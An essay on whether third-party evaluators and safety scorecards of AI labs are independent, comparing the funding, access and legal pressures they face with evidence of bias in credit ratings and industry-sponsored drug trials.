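Some comparisons come from organisations that also campaign, such as the Future of Life Institute. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht notes that safety advocates have made evaluations central to their policy work, helped by an "air of scientific neutrality". Leicht admires much of the technical work and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. But the remark also applies to scorecards, since a C+ looks like a measurement even when the people who chose the criteria want a particular law passed. Readers should know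 whether they are getting a measurement or an argument for a policy, and they can't learn this from a single letter grade.

The complaint that assessors rely on partial evidence is stronger, because assessors, including Stelling and colleagues, largely concede it. An assessor can answer that the lab could fix the problem by publishing more. That answer works for a missing whistleblower policy, but less well for details that would help an attacker. The lab has a good reason to withhold those details and may lose marks for doing so.

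The most serious charge is that rivals may be behind the criticism. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, raised it in October 2025, when he defended the company's subpoenas to non-profits by questioning who was funding the groups. The suspicion has some basis, since the labs are competitors.

Bak-Coleman, who is no defender of the labs, gives the clearest example of how such a tie could arise. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. If Anthropic does still hold it, Goodfire has an investor that might benefit from a damaging report on OpenAI. But Goodfire also has a relationship with OpenAI to protect, and its main audience there is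 OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz writes that the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". A reader who knew about both ties still could not predict which way Goodfire would be biased.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has proposed that rival labs in the United States and China examine each other's models. The labs would have the expertise, but they would also gain from each other's bad results. Some people told Axios that competition made the idea unlikely to happen.

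A lab under criticism has an obvious reason to change the subject to its critic's donors. But if a watchdog quotes a lab's promise and documents how the lab broke it, the quotation is equally accurate whoever funds the watchdog. Funding matters more for judgements that readers cannot check, such as the choice to investigate one lab and not another. The same is true of assessors with ties to labs, so people who hold this view have good reason to ask both groups to meet the same standard.

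### Goodwill is not enough

Henry Papadatos, executive director of SaferAI, told Axios in September 2026 that what the labs were doing was good, but "it's only based on their goodwill and I don't think that's sufficient". He also signed the Forum's letter. Someone can want better conditions for voluntary evaluation and still doubt that it will be enough.

The argument starts from the lab's power to decide whether to admit an evaluator, what to show them and when they leave. The lab would keep that power even if the evaluator returned every tainted grant and replaced every employee who has a friend at the lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot opt out of legally required supervision, whereas Anthropic could remove METR.

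The autumn's events support the point about access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November was narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four chosen organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

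OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI ran the programme without being forced to, but judged that it did not meet Altman's commitment. The episode shows that a lab can scale back a voluntary promise, but it does not yet show that the evaluators will be less than candid about what they do see, because their work has only begun.

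Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises the same problem with money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better but does not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic announced the deal on 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs. The arrangement appears to fail that condition, and nothing obliges Anthropic to change it.

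Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the labs would pay into, with their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, bringing in the first members. An evaluator would then depend less on any one lab. But the labs could still stop contributing, or take part and refuse to give evaluators access, so the fund would solve only the funding part of the problem.

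One view is that audits should be compulsory. In August 2026, a commentary in Fortune (2026) backed the FRONTIER Act, a proposed US law that would create independent oversight of the labs. It conceded that most expertise on the safety of the most capable models is inside the companies, but argued that the law would create a market for verification and draw engineers and auditors into it. This answers the claim that closeness to the labs is unavoidable, because it treats the shortage of independent experts as something a law could change. Training those experts would take years, though, and labs are releasing models now.

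News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, although lawmakers were still learning what auditing involves. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, warned in CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026) that when the law requires nothing, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies. The White House, however, would prefer the industry to police itself.

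Some people who study evaluation share parts of this view. Brundage and colleagues argue that even the best current third-party assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. Apollo concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if labs give their findings little weight. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on 22 October 2026, the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad raised what she called "inconvenient questions" about whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes furthest, arguing that evaluations make sense only alongside regulations that do not exist, and that evaluations draw effort away from passing those regulations.

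Legal requirements would not solve every problem. A law could require an audit and still let the lab choose and pay the auditor, which would not address Bak-Coleman's complaint. It could also put the audit under a government that has its own reasons to protect a national champion. A law would help people who write scorecards mainly by giving them better evidence to compare.

### Where the four views part

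People on all sides have argued more about principles than about predictions, but their arguments imply different answers to five questions.

| Question | Too close to the industry | Closeness is the price of knowledge | The critics need scrutiny too | Goodwill is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does money bend verdicts? | Yes, even when it passes through a charity. Labs get gentler treatment from assessors whose donors own their shares. | Rarely, if no payment depends on the findings and the assessor controls the text. | Yes, and often towards harshness, when the donor fears AI or backs a rival. | Sometimes, but a new source of money would change little while labs control the evidence. |
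| Do personal ties bend them? | Yes. Friends, former colleagues and job applicants go easier on a lab. | Disclosed ties do little harm, and insiders find problems that strangers miss. | Yes, including ties among critics who share the same convictions. | Somewhat, but a stranger whom the lab can remove is not much freer. |
| Does access buy silence? | Yes. Evaluators soften their findings to be invited back. | No, if the contract protects publication. Better access produces better criticism. | Lack of access does more damage, because critics judge labs on partial evidence. | Yes, mostly because labs keep the most sensitive subjects out of reach. |
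| Do legal threats deter? | Yes, but mainly critics outside the circle, since insiders seldom provoke a lab. | Yes, unless evaluators have contractual protection and secure funding. | Accurate critics have little to fear from questions about their backers. | Yes, until a law protects them. |
| Has any safeguard worked? | Disclosure alone has not. People with conflicts should step aside. | Yes. Disclosure and editorial control have allowed critical reports to appear. | Only safeguards that also bind the critics, such as naming donors and publishing methods. | Voluntary ones fail when they become costly to a lab. Compulsory ones can work. |

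The question about money is the easiest to test, at least in principle. If assessors with financial ties to a lab grade it more kindly than other assessors do on the same evidence, that would support the first view. If assessors backed by a lab's rivals or by donors who fear AI grade it more harshly, that would support the third. If the grades don't differ, that would support the second. The fourth could be true whatever the result, because it concerns what none of the assessors could see.

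Personal ties are harder to study, because the people with the closest ties often know the most. If former employees of a lab grade it more kindly than outsiders do, they may be protecting friends, or they may know about good practices the lab has never published. To tell which is true, someone would need to learn later which grades had been right, for example after an incident or a leak.

The useful evidence about access and legal threats is what happens after researchers criticise a lab. If the lab keeps giving access to evaluators who have embarrassed it, that weakens the claim that researchers stay quiet to keep their access. A lawsuit may deter several other organisations from publishing even if the one sued survives it.

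Showing that a safeguard works takes even longer, because it requires comparing verdicts from before and after it was introduced, or with and without it. Embedded evaluation at the labs is only months old. Credit rating agencies and drug researchers have worked under similar pressures for decades, and their verdicts can be checked, ratings against defaults and drug findings against patients' outcomes.

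## Does payment bend a rating? Evidence from credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Most ratings concern bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, and the borrower is called the issuer. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch produce most ratings. S&P's scale runs from AAA at the top to D for a borrower in default, in steps called notches, so A+ is one notch above A. The most important cutoff is just below BBB-. Many pension funds are not allowed to hold bonds rated lower than that, and insurers must keep more capital against riskier bonds. An issuer rated below BBB- pays more to borrow.

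Credit rating agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, point out that this only worked if subscribers didn't share the ratings, and that the agencies gave it up in the early 1970s, about when photocopying became cheap. They began charging the issuers they rated and giving the ratings away, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most deals, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in $212,500.

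Issuers want high ratings and investors want accurate ones, but only the issuers pay. The agencies usually reply that nobody would pay for a rating that investors had stopped believing, so an agency has more to lose from a bad reputation than from an angry client. That is plausible, but defaults are rare and can come many years after the rating, so an agency can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

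### Two agencies, two dates

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P waited until July 1974. For four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap as a natural experiment, a useful comparison that arose without researchers arranging it.

The study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A stronger economy or safer companies should have raised both agencies' ratings together, so a change in the difference between them points to something that happened at one agency. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

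Jiang and colleagues estimated that the rise was small, about 20% of a rating category on average, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a category. That lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had become more lenient in general, its ratings of other bonds would presumably have risen too.

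Higher ratings are not necessarily worse ones, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same switches and found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default than investor-paid ones. This could happen because a company that pays for a rating also gives the agency private information, which may have justified some of S&P's higher ratings. The pattern across bonds doesn't rule this out, because private information may be most useful for rating a financially shaky company. The experiment shows that the payer affected the rating, but not how much of the effect was a mistake.

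### Honest raters, biased rating

Ratings can also be too high when every agency is honest, if those seeking a rating ask several agencies and use only the most favourable result. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp described this practice, called rating shopping, in a 2009 paper and summarised their argument in an article for CEPR, a network of economists.

Suppose an issuer asks agencies to rate a bond whose true quality nobody knows, then publishes the highest rating it gets. Each agency is as likely to rate the bond too high as too low. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two-thirds of ratings fall within a notch of the truth.

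With two agencies, the higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average has no bias, so the whole bias is half the expected gap. For two independent errors of this kind the expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches, which makes the bias

1/√π ≈ 0.56 notches

With three agencies there are three gaps, one for each pair. Added together they come to exactly twice the distance from the lowest rating to the highest. That distance is therefore 3 × 1.13 / 2, or about 1.69 notches, on average. Because the errors are symmetric, the truth lies on average halfway along it, and the highest rating is too high by

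3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 notches

The bias comes entirely from the issuer's choice of what to publish, so an inspector could visit all three agencies and find nothing wrong. Investors who assumed that the published rating was the only one would be misled, but if they knew that the issuer had approached three agencies, they could subtract 0.85 notches and be right on average.

The effect grows with how much the raters disagree. If their typical error were a tenth of a notch, picking the best of three ratings would gain the issuer less than a tenth of a notch, and Skreta and Veldkamp argue that it would do better to publish all three and reassure investors. Shopping for the best rating becomes worthwhile when a security is complicated enough for honest experts to differ widely. They think this explains why issuers could pay for ratings from the 1970s onward without obvious inflation until complex mortgage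 securities arrived. An issuer might even make a security more complicated to get a wider spread of opinions to choose from.

Ratings shopping works only if the issuer can hide the worse ratings. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds in the United States mostly can't, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all the taxable ones sold to the public, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn cite several studies that looked for shopping in that market and found little.

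### Would more raters help?

Regulators and legislators had long hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test this. In the median industry, Fitch produced fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, and its share grew faster in some industries than in others. The two researchers examined how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed where Fitch's share grew most.

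A typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or about 14 percentage points) went with a rise in ratings equivalent to one company in five gaining a notch, or one in nine when comparing each company only with itself over time. The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

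Becker and Milbourn argue that rating agencies protect their reputations to win future business, and have less reason to do so when a rival may take that business. They tried to rule out other causes, for instance by predicting Fitch's growth from its position in 1995, before most of the changes they studied. But Fitch did not choose its industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang's *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that competition inflates ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that ratings depend on who pays for them.

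Competition may also have a different effect when readers pay. Becker and Milbourn mention research that found competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their recommendations.

### The mortgage years

The largest errors were in ratings of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank would pool many loans or bonds and sell claims on the pool in slices. Holders of the top slice were paid first and lost money last, so most of the pool could be rated AAA even if the underlying loans were poor. The agency's main decision was how large the AAA slice could be, and a larger slice made the deal more profitable to sell.

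Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained data on 916 CDOs from one of the big three agencies, including what the agency's own model had recommended. In a 2009 draft, they reported that the final AAA slice was larger than the model's in 84% of cases, and on average by 12.1 percentage points of the deal. The adjustments were biggest for the fifth of deals with the smallest recommended slices, where the model recommended 42.6% and the agency granted 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest recommended slices, the agency changed almost nothing.

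Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons for analysts to use their judgement and adjust the model's result, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses, but these did not explain the pattern. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, when they should have suffered milder ones if the analysts knew something reassuring. In the draft, Griffin and Tang also report that before April 2007 nearly all the AAA slices met only the agency's standard for AA. They estimate that those slices would have averaged BBB, eight notches lower, if the agency had followed both its model and its standard.

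*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) makes a second comparison, within a single agency, between the department that rated new deals and the one that monitored old ones. The two had different financial incentives, and the department rating new deals made more favorable assumptions. When its assumptions were especially favorable, the CDO was more likely to be downgraded later. Ignorance of a new kind of security can't easily explain this, since both departments worked for the same firm.

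Shopping probably explains only part of it. An issuer with two good ratings would normally publish both, so if shopping were the only cause, slices with two AAA ratings should have been safer than slices with one. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often. Agencies also adjusted their results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. That looks like catering, or giving clients what they want to keep their business.

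The bias left little written evidence. Griffin and Tang note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than two million emails from the agencies, and that the evidence of mishandling was mostly a few embarrassing messages. Researchers could detect the bias only when they could compare the published rating with another estimate for the same deal.

### Shareholders and future employers

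In 2000, Moody's became a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it for the next decade. They also held large stakes in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou asked whether Moody's gave those companies better ratings in *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017).

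Kedia and colleagues, like Jiang and colleagues, compared Moody's with S&P on the same bonds. In a 2015 draft covering 9,550 new bonds, they found that Moody's rated the linked companies 0.467 notches higher, relative to S&P, after allowing for differences between the companies and the bonds. When both agencies eventually made the same downgrade, Moody's was 71 days slower, but there was no such delay for upgrades. A full notch was worth about $400,000 a year in interest on an average bond.

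Fees can't easily explain the difference, because by then issuers were paying both agencies. Moody's also hadn't favoured the same companies before its listing. Kedia and colleagues considered whether Moody's gave higher ratings because it knew more about companies that shared its shareholders, but found no sign that those ratings went with a lower risk of default. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, used a different method and also found inflated ratings for companies linked to Berkshire. Moody's told the Financial Times that share ownership did not affect its ratings and that it kept its analysts well away from the commercial side of the business.

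Both things could be true, because the two firms' holdings were public and an analyst could have known which companies mattered to them without receiving an instruction. Kedia and colleagues suggest several ways the firms might have influenced the ratings, but their data show only the ratings themselves.

Individual analysts have their own reasons to rate companies generously. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more favorably than other agencies did. They did not do this for the other companies they covered, so general optimism is unlikely to explain the difference.

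The hope of a better job can also make an analyst work harder. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 Moody's analysts who had rated 24,406 complex securities, and found that accurate ones were much more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank. Analysts also became more accurate when such jobs were easier to get. General optimism did not improve their prospects, but optimism about a particular bank's deals raised their chance of a job there. Kempf concludes that, when limiting such moves, regulators should weigh the reduction in favouritism against the weaker incentives to do good work. A ban on all moves to banks would probably reduce analysts' effort more than a ban only on joining companies they had recently rated.

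Promotion inside an agency can have a similarly mixed effect. *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies* (Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter, 2016) found that Moody's tended to promote accurate analysts but was less likely to promote those who downgraded often.

### What the reforms changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, requires a rating agency to disclose when an analyst goes to work for a company the analyst helped to rate, and to review the ratings involved. Cornaggia and colleagues used these disclosures to identify analysts to study. The rule made one kind of bias easier to detect, but detecting it years later does not help the investors who relied on the rating.

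The Act left issuer-pays in place. Senator Al Franken had proposed a more radical change, in which a public board would choose the agency that gave each complex security its first rating. The issuer would still pay the agency but would not choose it. In the calculation above, this would cut the shopping bias from 0.85 notches to zero, because the issuer would have no set of ratings to choose from. It would also stop an agency from winning business by being lenient. But assigning securities purely by lottery would also remove the reward for accuracy, so the board would have needed to consider past performance.

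The Senate voted for the proposal, but the final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and never set up the board, so assigning raters remains untested in this market, though there is a good argument for it.

European regulators considered two stricter rules on ownership, according to Kedia and colleagues. One would have stopped agencies from rating securities issued by anyone who owned 10% or more of the agency, and the other would have stopped investors from buying more than 5% of an agency. The first would have missed most of the favouritism the researchers found, because the favoured bonds were issued by companies in which the agency's shareholders had invested, not by the shareholders themselves. The second would have covered both Berkshire and Davis.

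Some credit ratings are still inflated. Columbia Business School's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that private ratings, which agencies do not release to the public, are more inflated and less accurate than public ones, and that they allow insurers to understate their risks.

### How much carries over to AI

Most AI scorecards do not use the issuer-pays model. The Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F without charging it, and Mistral could not have prevented the grade by going to another rater. In that respect, scorecards resemble unsolicited credit ratings, which make it difficult for corporate bond issuers to shop for a favorable rating. A lab can still cite whichever scorecard rates it most favorably, but the others remain public.

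The comparison is much closer for third-party evaluators, some of which the labs choose and pay, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Suppose a lab hires three honest evaluators under contracts that let it decide which results to release. If it publishes only the best one, that result will be too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Control over publication matters more here than the evaluators' integrity. AI test results also resemble CDOs more than ordinary bonds, because much of the evidence is private and experts can reasonably disagree about what it means.

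Donors can produce a similar bias by choosing whom to fund. If a donor funded only the most lenient of three sincere assessors, the published grades would be too high by the same 0.85 standard deviations, and funding only the harshest would make them too low by as much. The evidence on Moody's shareholders suggests that a financial interest can matter even when it is separate from the fee, which is also relevant to donors who own shares in labs. But unlike a shareholder, a donor to a non-profit doesn't own it, and an assessor with many donors depends less on each of them.

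Biases of the size found in corporate bond ratings would be very hard to detect in a scorecard. One step on the *AI Safety Index*, from C to C+, is about 0.3 points, so a fifth of a step is 0.06. OpenAI lost its plus in the summer of 2026 after a drop half that size. Kedia and colleagues needed thousands of bonds to measure an effect of about half a notch, whereas the index covers nine companies. Researchers could borrow the method of comparing two raters on the same subject, but assessors of AI labs use different criteria and sometimes share evidence, so a difference between their grades is weaker evidence of bias than a difference between Moody's and S&P.

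Credit ratings can also be checked against defaults. With enough borrowers, anyone can see whether those rated BB defaulted more often than those rated A. AI safety grades have no comparable test because they don't forecast a defined event by a particular date. If a lab graded D goes five years without a disaster, the grade may have been too harsh or the lab may have been lucky, and a lab graded C+ that has a serious accident may still have had better practices than its competitors. An AI assessor who is consistently too lenient or too harsh could therefore keep a good reputation for much longer than a rating agency could.

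## Do sponsors bend research? Evidence from drug trials and drug safety

Drug companies pay for an estimated 70% of clinical trials, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). In most trials, researchers randomly assign patients to a new drug, an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill), and compare how many in each group improve. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking which treatment. Random assignment and blinding are meant to keep people's hopes and interests from affecting the result. If a sponsor's money can affect the result despite these protections, it could presumably also affect a scorecard of AI labs' safety practices, which has neither.

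### The size of the sponsor's advantage

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 in 100 sponsored studies would find that the product worked and 67 in 100 would reach a favourable conclusion. Only four papers had usable data on side effects, and their results were too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

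The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding. But their conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results, so a doctor who read only the conclusion was more likely to be misled.

Sponsored drugs might be better, since a company has reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work. To account for this, Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different funders. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored a trial against a placebo, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsor's advantage is the difference between the two gaps, 14 points.

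Oostrom found that across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective relative to the alternatives in the trial when its manufacturer was a sponsor. A drug counted as sponsored even if the only link was an author's declared tie to the company, but excluding those cases reduced the effect only slightly.

### When each company's drug wins

The advantage was larger between competitors. It was 39% for pairs of drugs that researchers also tested without company backing, and 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, where each company wants its own drug to win. For example, Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

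In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials that tested newer schizophrenia drugs directly against each other. They took 30 abstracts from the company-sponsored reports, hid the names and doses of the drugs, and asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsors which drug had come out ahead. The doctors agreed every time, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30.

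If each trial had been a fair coin toss, sponsors would win at least 27 of them about once in 237,000 attempts. The 27 wins alone don't prove bias, because a company might avoid trials it expects to lose. But the results also contradicted each other. Eli Lilly's trials tended to find its olanzapine better than Janssen's risperidone, while Janssen's tended to find the opposite.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for choices that could have helped the sponsor without anyone falsifying data. The most obvious was the dose of the competing drug. By the mid-1990s, research pointed to 4 to 8 mg of risperidone a day, because higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. Some competitors' trials still allowed up to 12 mg, or set 4 mg as the minimum, so doctors couldn't go lower when a patient had side effects. Janssen's own trials used ranges such as 2 to 6 mg. Too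 low a dose can be just as unfair, and several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg.

The choice of patients can also affect a trial's results. Risperidone had been on sale for years when newer drugs arrived, so a trial might include people for whom it had already failed. Researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded these people. In two trials, a drug had to achieve just over 60% of its competitor's effect to count as equally effective.

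A sponsor can also choose which outcome to emphasise. Suppose a useless drug has a 1-in-40 chance of looking significantly helpful on any one measure. If researchers check ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − (39/40)¹⁰ ≈ 22%

A trial report can give one of ten measures accurately and still mislead readers who don't know about the other nine. Heres and colleagues found reports that described favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a short sentence at the end, or left them out. Some companies presented one trial at several conferences under different lead authors, which made it look like several trials.

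Most of these choices were subtle, and Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove any one of the choices changed a result. They did not think the sponsors had set out to mislead. One of their proposed remedies is to ask the competing manufacturer to suggest the dose for its own drug.

Oostrom puts more weight on selective publication. Trials involving a manufacturer were much more likely to be published if its drug did well. Oostrom's data included results for only about 23% of the antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones Oostrom could find, including them would cut the sponsor's advantage by 50% to 90%, depending on how many are missing. Measurable design features, such as dose and trial length, explained about 4% of the advantage, although the margin of error ran up to 45%.

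Oostrom's result doesn't refute Heres and colleagues, because it comes mainly from antidepressants, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Oostrom also couldn't measure every part of a trial's design.

Readers could still learn something from biased trials by combining them. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. A doctor who had read only one company's trials could easily have picked a less effective drug.

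### Ties and opinions

Articles that comment on a drug's safety are closer to scorecards, because their authors weigh evidence that others produced. In 1995, doctors were arguing about whether calcium-channel blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure, caused heart attacks. In *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, Stelfox and colleagues (1998) took articles from the next year and a half, classified them by their position on the drugs, and asked the authors about their finances. Times Higher Education put the sample at 70 articles. Among authors who supported the drugs, 96% had financial ties to a company that made them, compared with 60% of neutral authors and 37% of critics.

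There is little evidence that makers of competing drugs were paying the critics of calcium-channel blockers. Only 43% of critics had ties to any drug company, and about 6% had ties only to companies that didn't make calcium-channel blockers. Sponsored trials provide stronger evidence of competitors' influence. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of two diabetes drugs, found less favourable results when a competitor was the sponsor.

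*Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (Wang and colleagues, 2010) similarly examined 202 articles about rosiglitazone, one of those two drugs. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold it as Avandia, and a 2007 analysis had linked it to heart attacks. Authors who viewed the drug favourably were 4.3 times as likely to have financial conflicts as those who viewed it unfavourably, according to the review *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The Independent's *Scientists' financial conflicts of interest may skew drug debate* reported that 87% of the favourable authors had ties to GSK.

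Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind, because companies also seek out doctors who already like their drugs. Authors' ties predicted their opinions well but were a poor guide to whether those opinions were correct. The authors with ties may even have been right. A large GSK trial called RECORD found no increase in heart attacks with Avandia, and *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* notes that an independent re-evaluation, requested by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), confirmed this. In 2002, a US government trial found that patients taking one calcium-channel blocker, amlodipine, had about as many heart attacks as those taking an older drug, although the original fears had mostly concerned shorter-acting drugs of the same type.

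### Dong, Olivieri and Buse

In 1987, the maker of Synthroid, the dominant thyroid drug in the United States, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three competing products. Both sides expected Synthroid to perform best. Dong signed a contract that barred publication without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990, the study had found all four products equivalent. It involved 22 women, according to *Generic form of Synthroid offers new choice* (1997). Dong's team estimated that switching from Synthroid could save $356 million a year.

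*Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), by an editor at the medical journal JAMA, recounts how Boots, which had taken over the manufacturer, spent the next four years attacking the study. The company complained to the university's chancellor and several department heads. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and JAMA planned to publish the paper in January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before the planned date. The university, which had a new lawyer, had told the researchers it would not defend them if Boots sued. One researcher said Boots had twice threatened to sue, which the company denied. Boots employees then published their own analysis of Dong's data, with the opposite conclusion, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor.

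The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in April 1996. That November the FDA accused the company, by then part of Knoll, of making misleading claims for Synthroid, and Knoll dropped its objection to publication. JAMA published the paper unchanged in April 1997. Knoll apologised for blocking it but still disputed its conclusions. Rennie doubts that Boots would have sued if the university had stood by Dong. Members of the American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against asking the company to allow publication.

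Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug made by Apotex that removes excess iron from patients who need regular transfusions. In 1995 she published encouraging results, but she later found that iron was building up again in some patients' livers. She had signed a confidentiality agreement, and in 1996 Apotex stopped the trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed the risk. She told her patients anyway and presented the findings at a scientific meeting, which Apotex tried to prevent. When Rennie was writing in 1997, her lawyer had advised her not to speak to him.

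Olivieri published her full results in 1998. Her hospital removed her as head of its programme in January 1999, then restored her authority within weeks, after scientists from abroad intervened. An inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded in 2001 that the hospital and the University of Toronto had failed to defend her. The university had been discussing a large donation from Apotex. Other specialists disputed her reading of the data. Regulators approved deferiprone for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate, in Europe in 1999 and in the United States in 2011.

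John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, was under no such contract when he suggested at two scientific meetings in 1999 that Avandia might carry heart risks. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Intimidation of Dr. John Buse and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2007) quotes emails in which executives at SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, called him the "Avandia Renegade". The company's head of research proposed suing Buse or launching a campaign for the drug, and telephoned Buse's former department chairman. Buse wrote to the company, "Please call off the dogs", and signed a letter it had drafted, which qualified his remarks. The company used the letter to reassure financial analysts.

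Buse said little in public for years, although he repeated his concerns in a letter to the FDA in 2000. In a private 2005 email, he said he was embarrassed "to have caved in". GSK first called the allegation of intimidation "absolutely false" and later said perhaps it could have handled its dealings with him better, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *GlaxoSmithKline Tried to Silence the Scientist Who Exposed the Dangers*.

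Buse had also consulted for the makers of a competing drug, Actos, and told the company that his chairman had heard him described as "being for sale". Later evidence only partly supported his suspicion about Avandia. RECORD counts against an increase in heart attacks, but a 2007 analysis of four trials, cited in *Thiazolidinediones*, found about twice as much heart failure among patients taking Avandia. Doctors in 1999 had reason to want his view regardless of what the later evidence showed.

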